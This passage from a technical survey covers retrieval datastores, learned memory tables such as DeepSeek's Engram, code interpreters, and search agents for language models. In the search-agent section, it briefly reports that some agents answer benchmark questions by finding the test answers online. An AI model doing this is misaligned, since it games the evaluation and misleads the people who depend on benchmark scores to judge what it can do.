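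To train the retriever, Rubin and Berant first use word matching to find 20 candidate passages for each chunk. A separate language model with 1.4 billion parameters then estimates how probable the next chunk is after each candidate. A candidate counts as useful if it makes the next chunk more probable than the two chunks immediately before the current one do. Training adjusts the retriever to rank the most useful candidates highest.

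This improved prediction on all four test collections, which included books, code and mathematical writing, though the model was small, with 12 layers, and was trained on only 65 billion tokens. Searching a single document also avoids RETRO's main difficulty, which is keeping an index of trillions of tokens up to date while the retriever changes. During training, the model retrieves from at most 16,384 tokens, which fit in memory.

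Longer contexts have since become an alternative for this use. Rubin and Berant's model can attend directly to only 2,048 tokens, so it needs a retriever to reach earlier parts of a book. A model with a long enough context can attend to those parts directly, although this takes more computation.

Longer contexts also made prompt-level retrieval easier. RA-DIT puts each retrieved passage in a separate copy of the prompt so the text fits within the model's context limit. It runs the model on all the copies and combines the predictions, giving more weight to more relevant passages. With a longer context, a developer can put all the passages into one prompt, and the model can compare them. This plausibly helped displace RETRO, but that is an inference from the timing and from how the methods work.

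### Training a model not to memorise facts

RETRO keeps its knowledge in its weights even though it has a datastore. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to prevent this by changing what the model learns from. They call their design a large memory language model (LMLM) and have also called it a *limited* memory language model.

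Zhao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark the specific facts in 1,000 documents and turn each into a database entry. They used these examples to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which then did the same for 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts and a copy of the text with a lookup before each fact. For example, a sentence about the opening of the Forth Bridge would contain a request for the opening date, followed by the returned value, "1890".

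During pretraining, the model learns to predict a database request and the text around it. The loss excludes the value the database returns, such as 1890, so the model isn't trained to memorise it. When someone uses the model, it writes the request itself, and a program inserts the closest match from the database.

Zhao and colleagues had the largest LMLM, with 382 million parameters, write biographies and measured the share of its claims that a trusted source supported. The LMLM scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B, which has about 18 times as many parameters. On T-REx, a test of filling in missing facts, the LMLM scored 58.1%, the ordinary model 52.0% and Llama 60.5%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with Llama is not entirely fair, because the LMLM trained only on Wikipedia.

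The facts moved at least partly out of the weights. Without its database, the LMLM scored 38.5% on T-REx, well below the ordinary model. Storing facts in a database also makes them easy to delete. In a separate experiment with fictional authors, Zhao and colleagues removed some of the authors' entries from the database. A statistical test then could not distinguish the model from one that had never seen those facts, and the model's other abilities did not suffer.

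Like RETRO, LMLM requires a lot of computation to prepare the training text. Training the largest LMLM took about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Preparing the text involves running an 8-billion-parameter model over it, and one pass takes nearly 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, not counting those needed to write the requests. The requests also make the text longer, so both training and use take more computation.

Zhao and colleagues compared a smaller LMLM, with 355 million parameters, to a model of the same size that had four Wikipedia articles in its prompt. The LMLM wrote more accurate biographies, scoring 23.9% against 20.1%, but the model with articles did far better on T-REx, scoring 75.8% against 58.7%. The model with articles was probably also at a disadvantage, because its listed scores without articles match those of OpenAI's original GPT-2, not those of the model that Zhao and colleagues trained on Wikipedia.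 They consider passages in the prompt better suited to knowledge that doesn't fit into short database entries, and suggest using the two methods together.

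## Can a lookup memory be trained as part of the model?

RETRO and the large memory language model look things up in text or a database, which people can read and edit. Researchers have also built lookup memories out of parameters. Each is a table of vectors trained with the rest of the network, and the model reads only a few of the vectors for each token. The table can hold billions of parameters while adding very little computation. Models with such tables do better on most tests than models without them, and DeepSeek released a large model with one in September 2026.

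### Memory layers

In a dense model, adding room for facts increases the computation for every token. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) describes a memory layer that avoids this. The layer contains a long list of keys, each paired with a value. Keys and values are both vectors that the model learns in training. The layer turns the model's current vector into a query, finds the few keys most similar to it, and returns a weighted average of their values.

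Comparing a query with a million keys would take a lot of computation, so the layer builds each key from two halves. With 1,024 first halves and 1,024 second halves, it can form about a million keys. It splits the query in two, finds the best matches for each half, and compares the query only with keys that combine those matches. A 12-layer model with one such memory did better than a 24-layer model without one and ran twice as fast.

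In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) at Meta enlarged the design to 128 billion memory parameters. They replaced three of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, with memory layers that share one table. Replacing six made the model worse than replacing three, so a table can't substitute for much of the ordinary network.

Their 1.3-billion-parameter dense model scored 32.6 on TriviaQA. Adding a memory of about 2 billion parameters raised this to 42.9, and the largest memory raised it to 62.1. Llama 2 7B scored 64.0 with about ten times as much training compute as the model with the largest memory, but a twentieth as many parameters.

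With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller but extended beyond trivia. After a trillion tokens of training, a memory of 64 billion parameters raised the MMLU score from 59.7% to 63.0% and the TriviaQA score from 63.6 to 68.2. Results on two programming tests were mixed.

Berges and colleagues also report that memory layers beat mixture-of-experts models of similar size and compute. But their comparison at 1.3 billion parameters used only four experts per layer, and current models typically use many more. DeepSeek made a stronger comparison.

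### How Engram looks up a phrase

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a memory that DeepSeek developed with Peking University. A memory layer searches with a vector that the network has computed, whereas Engram uses the last two or three tokens of the text to look up entries in a table.

Suppose the model is reading "The Forth Bridge opened in" and has reached "Bridge". Assume for simplicity that each word is one token. Engram first merges tokens that differ only in features such as capitalization or leading spaces, so "Forth Bridge" and "forth bridge" count as the same phrase. This shrinks DeepSeek's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. Engram then takes the last two tokens, "forth bridge", and the last three, "the forth bridge".

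A vocabulary of that size allows about 10 billion pairs and a million billion triples, far too many for each to have its own row in a table. Engram therefore uses hash functions, fixed formulas that turn any phrase into a row number. Different phrases sometimes get the same row, so Engram applies eight hash functions to the pair and eight to the triple, each with its own table. Two phrases that share a row in one table will probably have different rows in the others. Engram joins the 16 vectors it fetches into one memory vector, e.

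The fetched vectors are the same wherever the phrase appears, so they may not suit the passage. Engram compares them with the hidden state h, the vector that the network has computed so far for this position, which also reflects earlier words. It calculates a gate between 0 and 1:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here k is a learned transformation of e, d is the number of entries in h and in k, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Engram rescales h and k to a standard size before computing α. It then multiplies a second transformation of e by α, so a poor match contributes almost nothing. Finally, it mixes in a little information from nearby positions and adds the result to the hidden state, which passes through the usual attention and expert layers.

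When Cheng and colleagues plotted the gate on sample sentences, it opened widest at the ends of names and stock phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

This design limits which facts the table can supply directly. When the model has to predict "1890", the last three tokens are "Bridge opened in", which would be the same for any bridge. The table can add information about the Forth Bridge only where its name appears, and attention then has to carry the relevant part forward to the date.

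### Dividing parameters between experts and memory

Cheng and colleagues asked how many of the parameters that a mixture of experts leaves unused for a given token should go to a lookup table instead. They removed experts and enlarged the table to match, keeping the total number of parameters, the number used per token and the training compute fixed. The models had 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion parameters, about a tenth of them active per token.

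The loss followed a U-shaped curve, and at both model sizes it was lowest when 20–25% of the spare parameters were in the table. For the larger model, the loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 near the best split, which makes the correct token about 1.4% more probable on average. With about 60% of the spare parameters in the table, the model still did as well as one with experts alone. Beyond that it did worse, because a fixed table can't do computation that depends on context.

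In a separate experiment, they kept the rest of the model unchanged and added up to 13 billion parameters of memory. The loss kept falling by a similar amount each time the memory grew by the same factor. Singh and colleagues found roughly the same pattern for text datastores.

Cheng and colleagues then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens. The first two models in the table below have the same total size, but the second has 55 routed experts per layer instead of 72, with 5.7 billion parameters of memory replacing the removed experts. The third also has 55 routed experts per layer but has 18.5 billion parameters of memory. All three use 3.8 billion parameters per token.

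| Test | Experts only, 26.7B | Engram, 26.7B | Engram, 39.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts, many obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

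At equal size, the memory added 5.0 points on BBH but only 3.0 on MMLU. (The abstract's figure of 3.4 for MMLU is the gain on a corrected version of the exam.) It added still less on TriviaQA and almost nothing on PopQA. Such small gains on factual tests are surprising for a memory, but they fit Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model's capacity for facts depends mainly on its total number of parameters. Experts store facts too, so replacing some of them with a table leaves the total capacity about the same. PopQA improved more with a bigger table.

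Measured by loss, Engram saves little training compute. It reached the expert-only model's final loss after about 46,000 of 50,000 training steps, which implies a compute multiplier of roughly 1.09. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because loss partway through a run is usually higher than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop at that step. Fang and colleagues found a multiplier of nearly 5 for retrieval, but they measured it on MMLU rather than loss.

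### Why did reasoning improve?

Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary models waste their early layers on recognising fixed phrases. They cite an earlier experiment in which a model read "Diana, Princess of Wales". After two layers, the model's vector for the last word represented Wales, the country. After four, it represented the title, and it didn't represent Diana herself until the sixth. A lookup table can supply information about the phrase immediately, which would leave more layers for reasoning.

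They tested this by reading a prediction off each layer. The predictions from Engram's early layers were closer to its final ones than the expert-only model's were to its own. They also compared the two models' internal vectors for names, and Engram's fifth layer most resembled about the twelfth layer of the expert-only model. In a smaller model, a single memory worked best at the second layer and helped less the deeper they put it, as expected if it replaces the work of early layers.

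The memory may also free attention to handle distant text. Cheng and colleagues took versions of the two models with equal pretraining loss and gave both the same further training on long documents. On a test of finding several facts planted in a long text, Engram then scored 97.0% and the expert-only model 84.2%.

All of this is consistent with their explanation, but it doesn't show that the freed layers caused the gains on BBH. A comparison with an expert-only model that has more layers would test this more directly.

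With the memory switched off, the model kept 93% of its score on C3, a Chinese reading test, but only 29% on TriviaQA. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the memory is the main store of factual knowledge. By contrast, RETRO with its datastore off did no worse than an ordinary model.

However, Engram was never trained without its table, and it may need the table to recognise names. If the model can't identify "Diana, Princess of Wales", it can't recall her birthday, even if the birthday is stored in an expert. The test shows that factual recall depends on the table, but it doesn't show that the table holds all the facts.

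### Keeping the table off the accelerator

Language models usually run on GPUs, whose fast memory is expensive and limited. Engram's row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the system can keep the table in the computer's ordinary memory and fetch the rows while the GPU works on earlier layers. In a mixture of experts, the router chooses experts using the hidden state, so the parameters it needs aren't determined until the model reaches that layer.

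Cheng and colleagues put a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory and attached it to two dense models. Output fell from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second (1.9%) for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 6,316 to 6,140 (2.8%) for the 8-billion-parameter model. The test measured only speed, so it doesn't show how much a table of that size would improve answers. During training, the tables still have to be spread across the GPUs.

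Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL*, found a larger slowdown. Engram's weights were not public, so they imitated its lookups and computation in two Qwen models of similar size but did not use the results. Throughput fell by about 7–8% with the table in ordinary memory and 7–9% with it in a memory pool that several servers can share. They used different GPUs and software, which may explain the larger slowdown.

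Each layer with a memory needs only about 5 kilobytes of data per token, but the time available to fetch it is a harder constraint. In a 32-billion-parameter model that Ma and colleagues analysed, the system would have about 56 millionths of a second to fetch the rows for a memory at the second layer.

### Fetching a block for each question

Phones and laptops have even less fast memory. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) describe a design from Apple that fetches parameters once per question instead of once per token. They sorted 3.2 billion training documents by topic into 16 groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated the split twice more. Each group at the levels they use has its own block of parameters, trained only on documents from that group. For a question about a chemical element, the system might fetch one block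 for science, one for chemistry and one for metals, and add them to a small model's feed-forward layers.

A model with 160 million parameters scored 34.1% on tests of specific knowledge. With 18 million more parameters, fetched in blocks from a bank of 4.6 billion, it scored 40.3%, about the same as an ordinary model with 410 million. Part of the gain came from doubling the training text. With a general-purpose block of the same size, trained alongside the others, the model scored 35.7%, so choosing the right blocks accounts for 4.6 of the 6.2 points gained.

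The blocks helped most with facts that rarely appear in the training text. A 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic number for 17% of the least-mentioned elements without fetched memory and 83% with it. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that training on unrelated documents overwrites rare facts in ordinary parameters, and that storing those facts in separate blocks protects them.

They also compared the memory with text retrieval. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% alone, 49.2% with passages from Wikipedia and 52.4% with fetched parameters. The memory added about 10% to the computation and the passages about 70%. But these models were not trained to use retrieved passages, and such training made a large difference in Atlas. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone for the 410-million-parameter model, which scored 41.6% with Wikipedia passages, 44.5%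 with fetched parameters and 45.7% with both.

### Use in a released model

DeepSeek did not use Engram in V4, the model family it released in April 2026. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists more tables of this kind as future work. DeepSeek adopted Engram in V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) announced on 10 September as the smallest model in a new family.

According to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model, the model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in Engram. It uses 8 billion for each token of the prompt and 16 billion for each token it writes. Engram therefore holds about 27% of the spare parameters, close to the 20–25% that worked best in the small experiments. Helix, a software vendor, says the memory is split evenly between two layers and now also looks up four-token phrases.

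DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash beats the larger V4-Pro on benchmarks, but DeepSeek also changed the architecture, the pretraining methods and the reinforcement learning. Nobody has published a test that isolates Engram's contribution. Companies that keep their architectures secret may use similar tables, but outsiders cannot tell.

### Is the table inside or outside the model?

Engram's table is part of the model in that people create and change it through training. Training sets every row, and nobody can look up a fact in the table, such as the date the Forth Bridge opened, and read it as text. Correcting that date requires more training, whereas Izacard and colleagues updated Atlas by swapping in a newer copy of Wikipedia. Because many phrases share each row, deleting one fact could also damage others.

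The table is more like a datastore in that it can sit outside the accelerator and the model reads the same number of rows however large the table gets. Apple's blocks are even more like a datastore, since a developer can withhold some or train new ones for a finished model. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%.

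*Memory³* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs a document through the model once and saves some of the vectors that attention would use if the document were in the prompt. The system can load these vectors later without processing the text again. This form of memory is even harder to classify, and Yang and colleagues write that it may or may not count as parameters.

They suggest choosing a format by its cost instead. If the system will use a piece of knowledge n times, its total cost is

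cost of storing it + n × cost of using it

Storing plain text takes no computation, but the model has to process the text at every use. Training knowledge into parameters takes a lot of computation, but using it afterward takes little. For their 2.4-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues estimate that saved vectors take the least computation for knowledge with between about 0.5 and 13,400 expected uses. Text takes the least below that range, and parameters take the least above it. The estimate doesn't count storage space, and saved vectors take up much more of it than text.

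Lookup tables also make a model's parameter count less informative. Berges and colleagues' largest model has 139 billion parameters but scores slightly below a 7-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, because it uses only a tiny share of its table for each token. The 6ND rule counts only the parameters a model uses per token, so it excludes nearly all of the table.

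## What do calculators and code interpreters add to a model?

Calculators and code interpreters can carry out calculations for a model, while datastores and lookup tables only supply stored information. A short program can do work that a model would need millions of tokens to write out. In experiments with small models, an interpreter makes many more mathematics problems solvable. It helps much less with geometry, and a text-only model with enough training and enough tokens for reasoning can often do as well.

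### From calculators to programs

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Even the larger of the OpenAI GPT-3 models they fine-tuned on these problems often got the arithmetic wrong. They therefore marked the calculations in the training solutions, so that the models learned to mark their own. Whenever a model wrote a marked calculation, a calculator computed the result and inserted it in place of the model's own next tokens.

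Cobbe and colleagues estimated that even with the calculator, a fine-tuned model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. This was a rough extension of a trend, and it soon proved too high as methods improved. Most of the mistakes that remained with the calculator were probably in deciding what to calculate, which a calculator can't help with.

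*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) hands the whole calculation to a Python interpreter instead of single sums. To work out how many loaves a bakery has left, for example, the model writes a short program with one variable for the loaves baked, another for the loaves sold, and a last line that subtracts the second from the first. The interpreter runs the program to get the answer, which the model never states itself. The model learns the format from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights.

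OpenAI's Codex solved 72.0% of GSM8K problems when it wrote programs for an interpreter to run. With chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning in words before answering, Codex solved 65.6% and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved 56.9%. The interpreter therefore accounts for only 6.4 points of the 15.1-point lead over PaLM, and the difference between the two models accounts for the rest.

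The interpreter helped far more when the numbers were large. Half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so Gao and colleagues made a harder version by replacing one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. The model then solved 23.1% of the problems with chain of thought and 61.2% by writing programs for the interpreter to run. In 16 of the 25 chain-of-thought cases they inspected, the model's written reasoning was nearly the same for both versions of the problem, which suggests that arithmetic caused most of the failures.

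When the numbers were small, extra computation could provide much of the benefit of an interpreter. Gao and colleagues had Codex try each original problem 40 times and took its most common answer. This raised the score for chain of thought to 78.0% and the score for programs to 80.4%, cutting the gap from 6.4 points to 2.4.

### How Toolformer learned to call tools

In these experiments, the prompt led the model to write a program for every problem. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) instead trained a model to call a tool only when it would help. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation model and a question-answering system, Atlas.

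They first showed GPT-J a handful of example calls and had it insert possible calls into ordinary web text. Suppose a page reports that 400 of 1,400 people passed a test, or 29%. GPT-J might insert a call to the calculator for 400 ÷ 1,400 just before "29%". The system runs the call, which returns 0.29, and checks whether this result helps GPT-J predict the words that follow. It keeps the call only if

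L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is GPT-J's loss on the tokens that follow, given the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss without the call or the loss with the call but no result, whichever is lower. Using the lower loss ensures that the result itself is useful, not just the wording of the request. The losses cover only the next five tokens, with the most weight on the first, so a call has to come right before the text it helps with. The threshold τ varies by tool, and at τ = 1 a result has to make the next tokens about 2.7 times as probable on average.

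Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls in place to produce Toolformer. This method doesn't require people to label useful calls, but it needs a lot of text. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calls to the calculator. The filter also lets some useless calls through, such as a search for "fast train success" that returned a passage about a pop song.

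The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests of mathematics and three of factual knowledge. For the factual tests, Schick and colleagues switched off the question-answering tool, so Toolformer relied mostly on Wikipedia search.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (mathematics) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
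| MAWPS (mathematics) | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| Web Questions | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

Toolformer beat GPT-3 on all three mathematics tests but lost on all three factual question-answering tests. Schick and colleagues blame those losses on its simple search engine and its inability to reword a query or look through further results. Toolformer could also make only one tool call per question, and it couldn't feed the output of one tool into another.

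GPT-3's mathematics scores also make the calculator look more valuable than it was. GPT-3 had no tools and no examples of how to solve the problems. When Gao and colleagues gave Codex a few examples, it solved 69.9% of SVAMP problems without an interpreter or any written reasoning. Codex was a newer model, but the difference suggests GPT-3's low score was not mainly due to poor arithmetic.

Schick and colleagues also trained four smaller models, with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, to use three of the tools. The tools began to help at around 775 million parameters. Smaller models did about equally well with and without them, except that Wikipedia search helped even some of these models. As models grew, they scored higher without tools but also got better at using them, so GPT-J still scored much higher with tools than without.

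### Why a larger network is a poor substitute for running code

A dense model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, whether the token is "the" or the last digit of a long product. But multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² single-digit multiplications, so a long enough product needs more steps than the model can do before it writes the answer. Writing out intermediate steps helps because each extra token adds computation. Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it went straight to the answer.

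However, the model can also make a mistake at every step. If it gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a 1,000-step calculation is right only 37% of the time. Newer models that reason at length often notice and correct their mistakes, but checking takes more tokens.

A larger network makes fewer mistakes per step, which is enough for short calculations. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) tested two Llama models on checking calculations with three-digit numbers. The 1-billion-parameter model did much worse as the calculations got longer, while the 3-billion-parameter model stayed accurate. Letting the smaller model write and run code reversed most of its decline.

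Kang and colleagues also prove that, to check sums of numbers below M almost perfectly, a model without a tool has to memorise an amount of information that grows with M³. With a tool, it doesn't have to memorise any. But the proof treats every sum as a separate fact. A network can also learn the method of addition, as the 3-billion-parameter model may largely have done.

No realistic increase in a model's size is enough for long calculations. Suppose someone asks how many whole numbers up to ten million read the same backwards in both decimal and binary. A program to count them needs only a loop and a test, which take a few dozen tokens, and an ordinary computer can run it in under a minute. If a model of Chinchilla's size checked every number in text, at even ten tokens each, it would write 100 million tokens and use at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. To have an even chance of getting every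 check right, it would need an error rate of no more than about one in 14 million checks. A model ten times larger would still have to write 100 million tokens, and each would take ten times as much computation.

Mathematical insight can replace some of the computation. Only about 11,000 numbers in that range read the same backwards in decimal, so a model could list those and check each one in binary. At the same ten tokens per number, this would take 110,000 tokens, which is still a lot.

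### Lin and Xu's two theorems

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) tried to prove that an interpreter lets a model do things it otherwise couldn't. They were responding to an argument about reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. According to this argument, training on text alone only changes how likely a model's possible outputs are, so it can never find a correct solution that starts with zero probability.

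The first theorem is about a model's support, the set of outputs it produces with at least some small probability ε. A model with a tool can produce anything the same model could produce without one, because it can simply ignore the tool. To show that it can also produce more, Lin and Xu imagine a problem whose solution includes the output of a random oracle. This is a theoretical black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input, and the same string whenever it receives that input again. A model with access to the oracle can ask for the string, but a model without access has to guess it. Therefore

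P(solution without the tool) = P(solution with the tool) × 2^(−m)

For a 128-bit string, 2^(−m) is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Any ε between the two probabilities therefore puts the solution in the support of the model with the tool and outside the support of the model without it.

The proof works because the oracle's output follows no rule, so a model can't derive it by reasoning. The output is more like the opening date of the Forth Bridge than the result of a multiplication, which a model can work out step by step. Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealised version of real hash functions such as SHA-256, but those functions have published algorithms that a model could in principle follow in text. The theorem shows that some problems need a tool, but it doesn't show that typical problems do.

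The second theorem, which is closer to practice, concerns strategies. Two solutions count as the same strategy if they use the same core algorithm, and a strategy is feasible if the model can carry it out within a fixed token budget, including the tool's input and output. Working through a loop in text takes more tokens as the number of cases grows, while the program stays the same length. So for any budget, some problems are large enough that only the program fits. Lin and Xu's experiments allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, which is enough to work through about 1,600 cases in text at ten tokens per case.

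This argument compares two ways of carrying out one algorithm, so it doesn't rule out a different algorithm with fewer steps, such as the shortcut for palindromes. The budget also leaves out the interpreter's running time, which limits what a program can do. A program can also be long. Lin and Xu give the example of solving 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns with a single call, but if the equations are in the prompt rather than in a file, the model has to copy about a million coefficients into its code.

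### Does an interpreter make more problems solvable?

Lin and Xu tested their claims with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on 10,000 mathematics problems with a Python interpreter and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. They evaluated it on the 30 problems in each of the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition, and on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

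| Test | Attempts (k) | With interpreter | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH (512 problems) | 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Omni-MATH (512 problems) | 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

If the interpreter only made the model more reliable, the text-only model should catch up given many attempts, but it hardly did on Omni-MATH. After 256 attempts, 15.4% of the problems had been solved only with the interpreter and 1.8% only without it. The AIME results for 256 attempts are weaker evidence because they depend on two problems in 2024 and three in 2025.

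The comparison may not isolate the effect of the interpreter. Lin and Xu label the model with the interpreter as trained by reinforcement learning but call the text-only model just "Qwen3 8B", although they had also trained a text-only version. If the baseline lacked this training, the training itself probably explains some of the gain on the first attempt. It is less likely to explain the gain at 256 attempts, because earlier work cited by Lin and Xu found that text-only training often lowers scores when a model gets many attempts. The limit of 16,384 tokens may also have cut off some long text solutions.

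*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to reason in text and with code, without changing its weights. The model solved more problems with code on all four tests. Given many attempts, the original model with code even outperformed the version the researchers had trained to use code. The interpreter therefore seems to widen the range of problems a model can solve, while training makes success on the first attempt more likely.

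An interpreter can help even with problems that aren't mostly computation. Lin and Xu had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (fundamentally abstract) to 5 (directly solvable with a textbook algorithm). The interpreter helped most with the highly rated problems, but even on those rated 2.5 or lower, the model with the interpreter scored about 9 points higher after 256 attempts than the model without it.

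One of the model's solutions shows how insight and computation can work together. The problem concerns polygons with m sides of length a and n sides of length b that fit exactly inside a circle of radius a + b. It asks for how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, such a polygon exists. The model worked out that, with x = a/(a + b), the sides must satisfy

m arcsin(x/2) + n arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

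It then wrote a program to look for a solution to the equation for each of the 10,000 pairs. On other problems, it used code to test a guess on a few examples before attempting a proof.

However, these tests are scored only on the final answer. Gemini rated each problem from a known solution, and a program can sometimes reach the answer without the insight in that solution, for instance by trying small cases until a pattern appears. The 9-point gain shows that an interpreter helps with problems that people solve by insight, but not that it improves the model's insight.

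### Reinforcement learning with an interpreter

Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models that can run code while they work on a problem. Bai and colleagues found that, after such training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 42.3% of AIME 2024 and 29.2% of AIME 2025. The best scores among their text-only comparison models of similar size were 31.3% and 15.4%.

*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains for Qwen3-8B too. The model's score rose from 43.8% to 67.5% on AIME 2024 and from 37.9% to 59.2% on AIME 2025. An initial training stage, in which the model only imitated worked examples, lowered its scores to 40.8% and 27.3%, so the gains came from the reinforcement learning that followed. The main results don't include a text-only model with the same amount of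 practice, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the interpreter.

The benefit also depends on the area of mathematics. Bai and colleagues found that code clearly helped with algebra, number theory and combinatorics but barely with geometry, even after training. They argue that the hard part of a geometry problem is setting up the figure correctly, and that an exact calculation from a wrong set-up still gives a wrong answer.

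Code that runs without errors can mislead a model in any subject. In 36% of the trained model's wrong answers to AIME problems, all the code had run without an error. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model tends to accept results from error-free code without checking its own reasoning. Error messages can be more useful because they make the model recheck its work. Code had failed to run in 39% of its correct answers.

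Using a code interpreter earlier and more often doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. Lin and Xu changed their training method to encourage earlier calls. The first call moved from around the 4,000th token of an answer to around the 1,000th, and the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same.

Text-only models that reason at length are harder to outperform. Bai and colleagues compared their trained model, which uses an interpreter, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason in text from the outputs of a much larger model. The DeepSeek model averaged 44.7% on three difficult tests and theirs averaged 34.4%, but the DeepSeek model used about 13,800 tokens per answer, eight times as many as theirs.

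Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, gave a code interpreter to models that already reasoned at length. They noticed that these models often worked through calculations in text before running any code, then rechecked the interpreter's results in text. To discourage this, they edited 30 worked solutions, adding remarks such as a reminder that Python's arithmetic needs no checking. They used these solutions to start training two DeepSeek models.

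For the 32-billion-parameter model, this training raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 77.5% to 81.3%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, further training that included reinforcement learning raised the average from 48.1% to 56.4%. On the AIME problems, the method cut the number of tokens by about 30% for the larger model and by half for the smaller one.

Text-only training produced similar scores. DeepScaleR, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 56.3%, and QwQ-32B, with 32 billion, averaged 82.2%. ReTool, another 32-billion-parameter model trained with an interpreter, averaged 76.6%, slightly less than DeepSeek's text-only model. At this size, the interpreter's clearest advantage was shorter answers. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B used about 14,000 tokens per problem, while the best model that Li and colleagues trained with their edited solutions used about 7,000 and scored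 nearly as well.

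## How do models learn to search, and does more searching keep helping?

A code interpreter runs a program exactly as written, but a search engine may return irrelevant pages or nothing useful. A model that searches therefore has to assess the results and decide whether to search again. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to do this. On one set of web-search questions, the best agents answer over 90% correctly, while people who search for hours solve about 30%. Longer searches probably explain part of this progress, but published results seldom separate their effect from that of more training. Models also answer some of the questions using information stored in their parameters, and a few by finding the test answers online.

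### From one lookup to many

Most of the question-answering systems described so far search once, using the question as the query. This fails when the question doesn't contain the words needed to find the answer. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. A single search will probably find a page about the perfume, which names Britney Spears but may not give her birthplace. A system can only search for it after reading that page. Researchers call questions like this multi-hop.

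OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), an early attempt to train a model to search, answered questions using a web browser and learned from human feedback. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) describes later methods. Some, such as ReAct, only prompted a model to alternate between reasoning and searching. Others, including Toolformer, trained a model on examples of tool calls, but good examples of long searches are hard to collect in large numbers. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only questions with known answers.

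### How Search-R1 works

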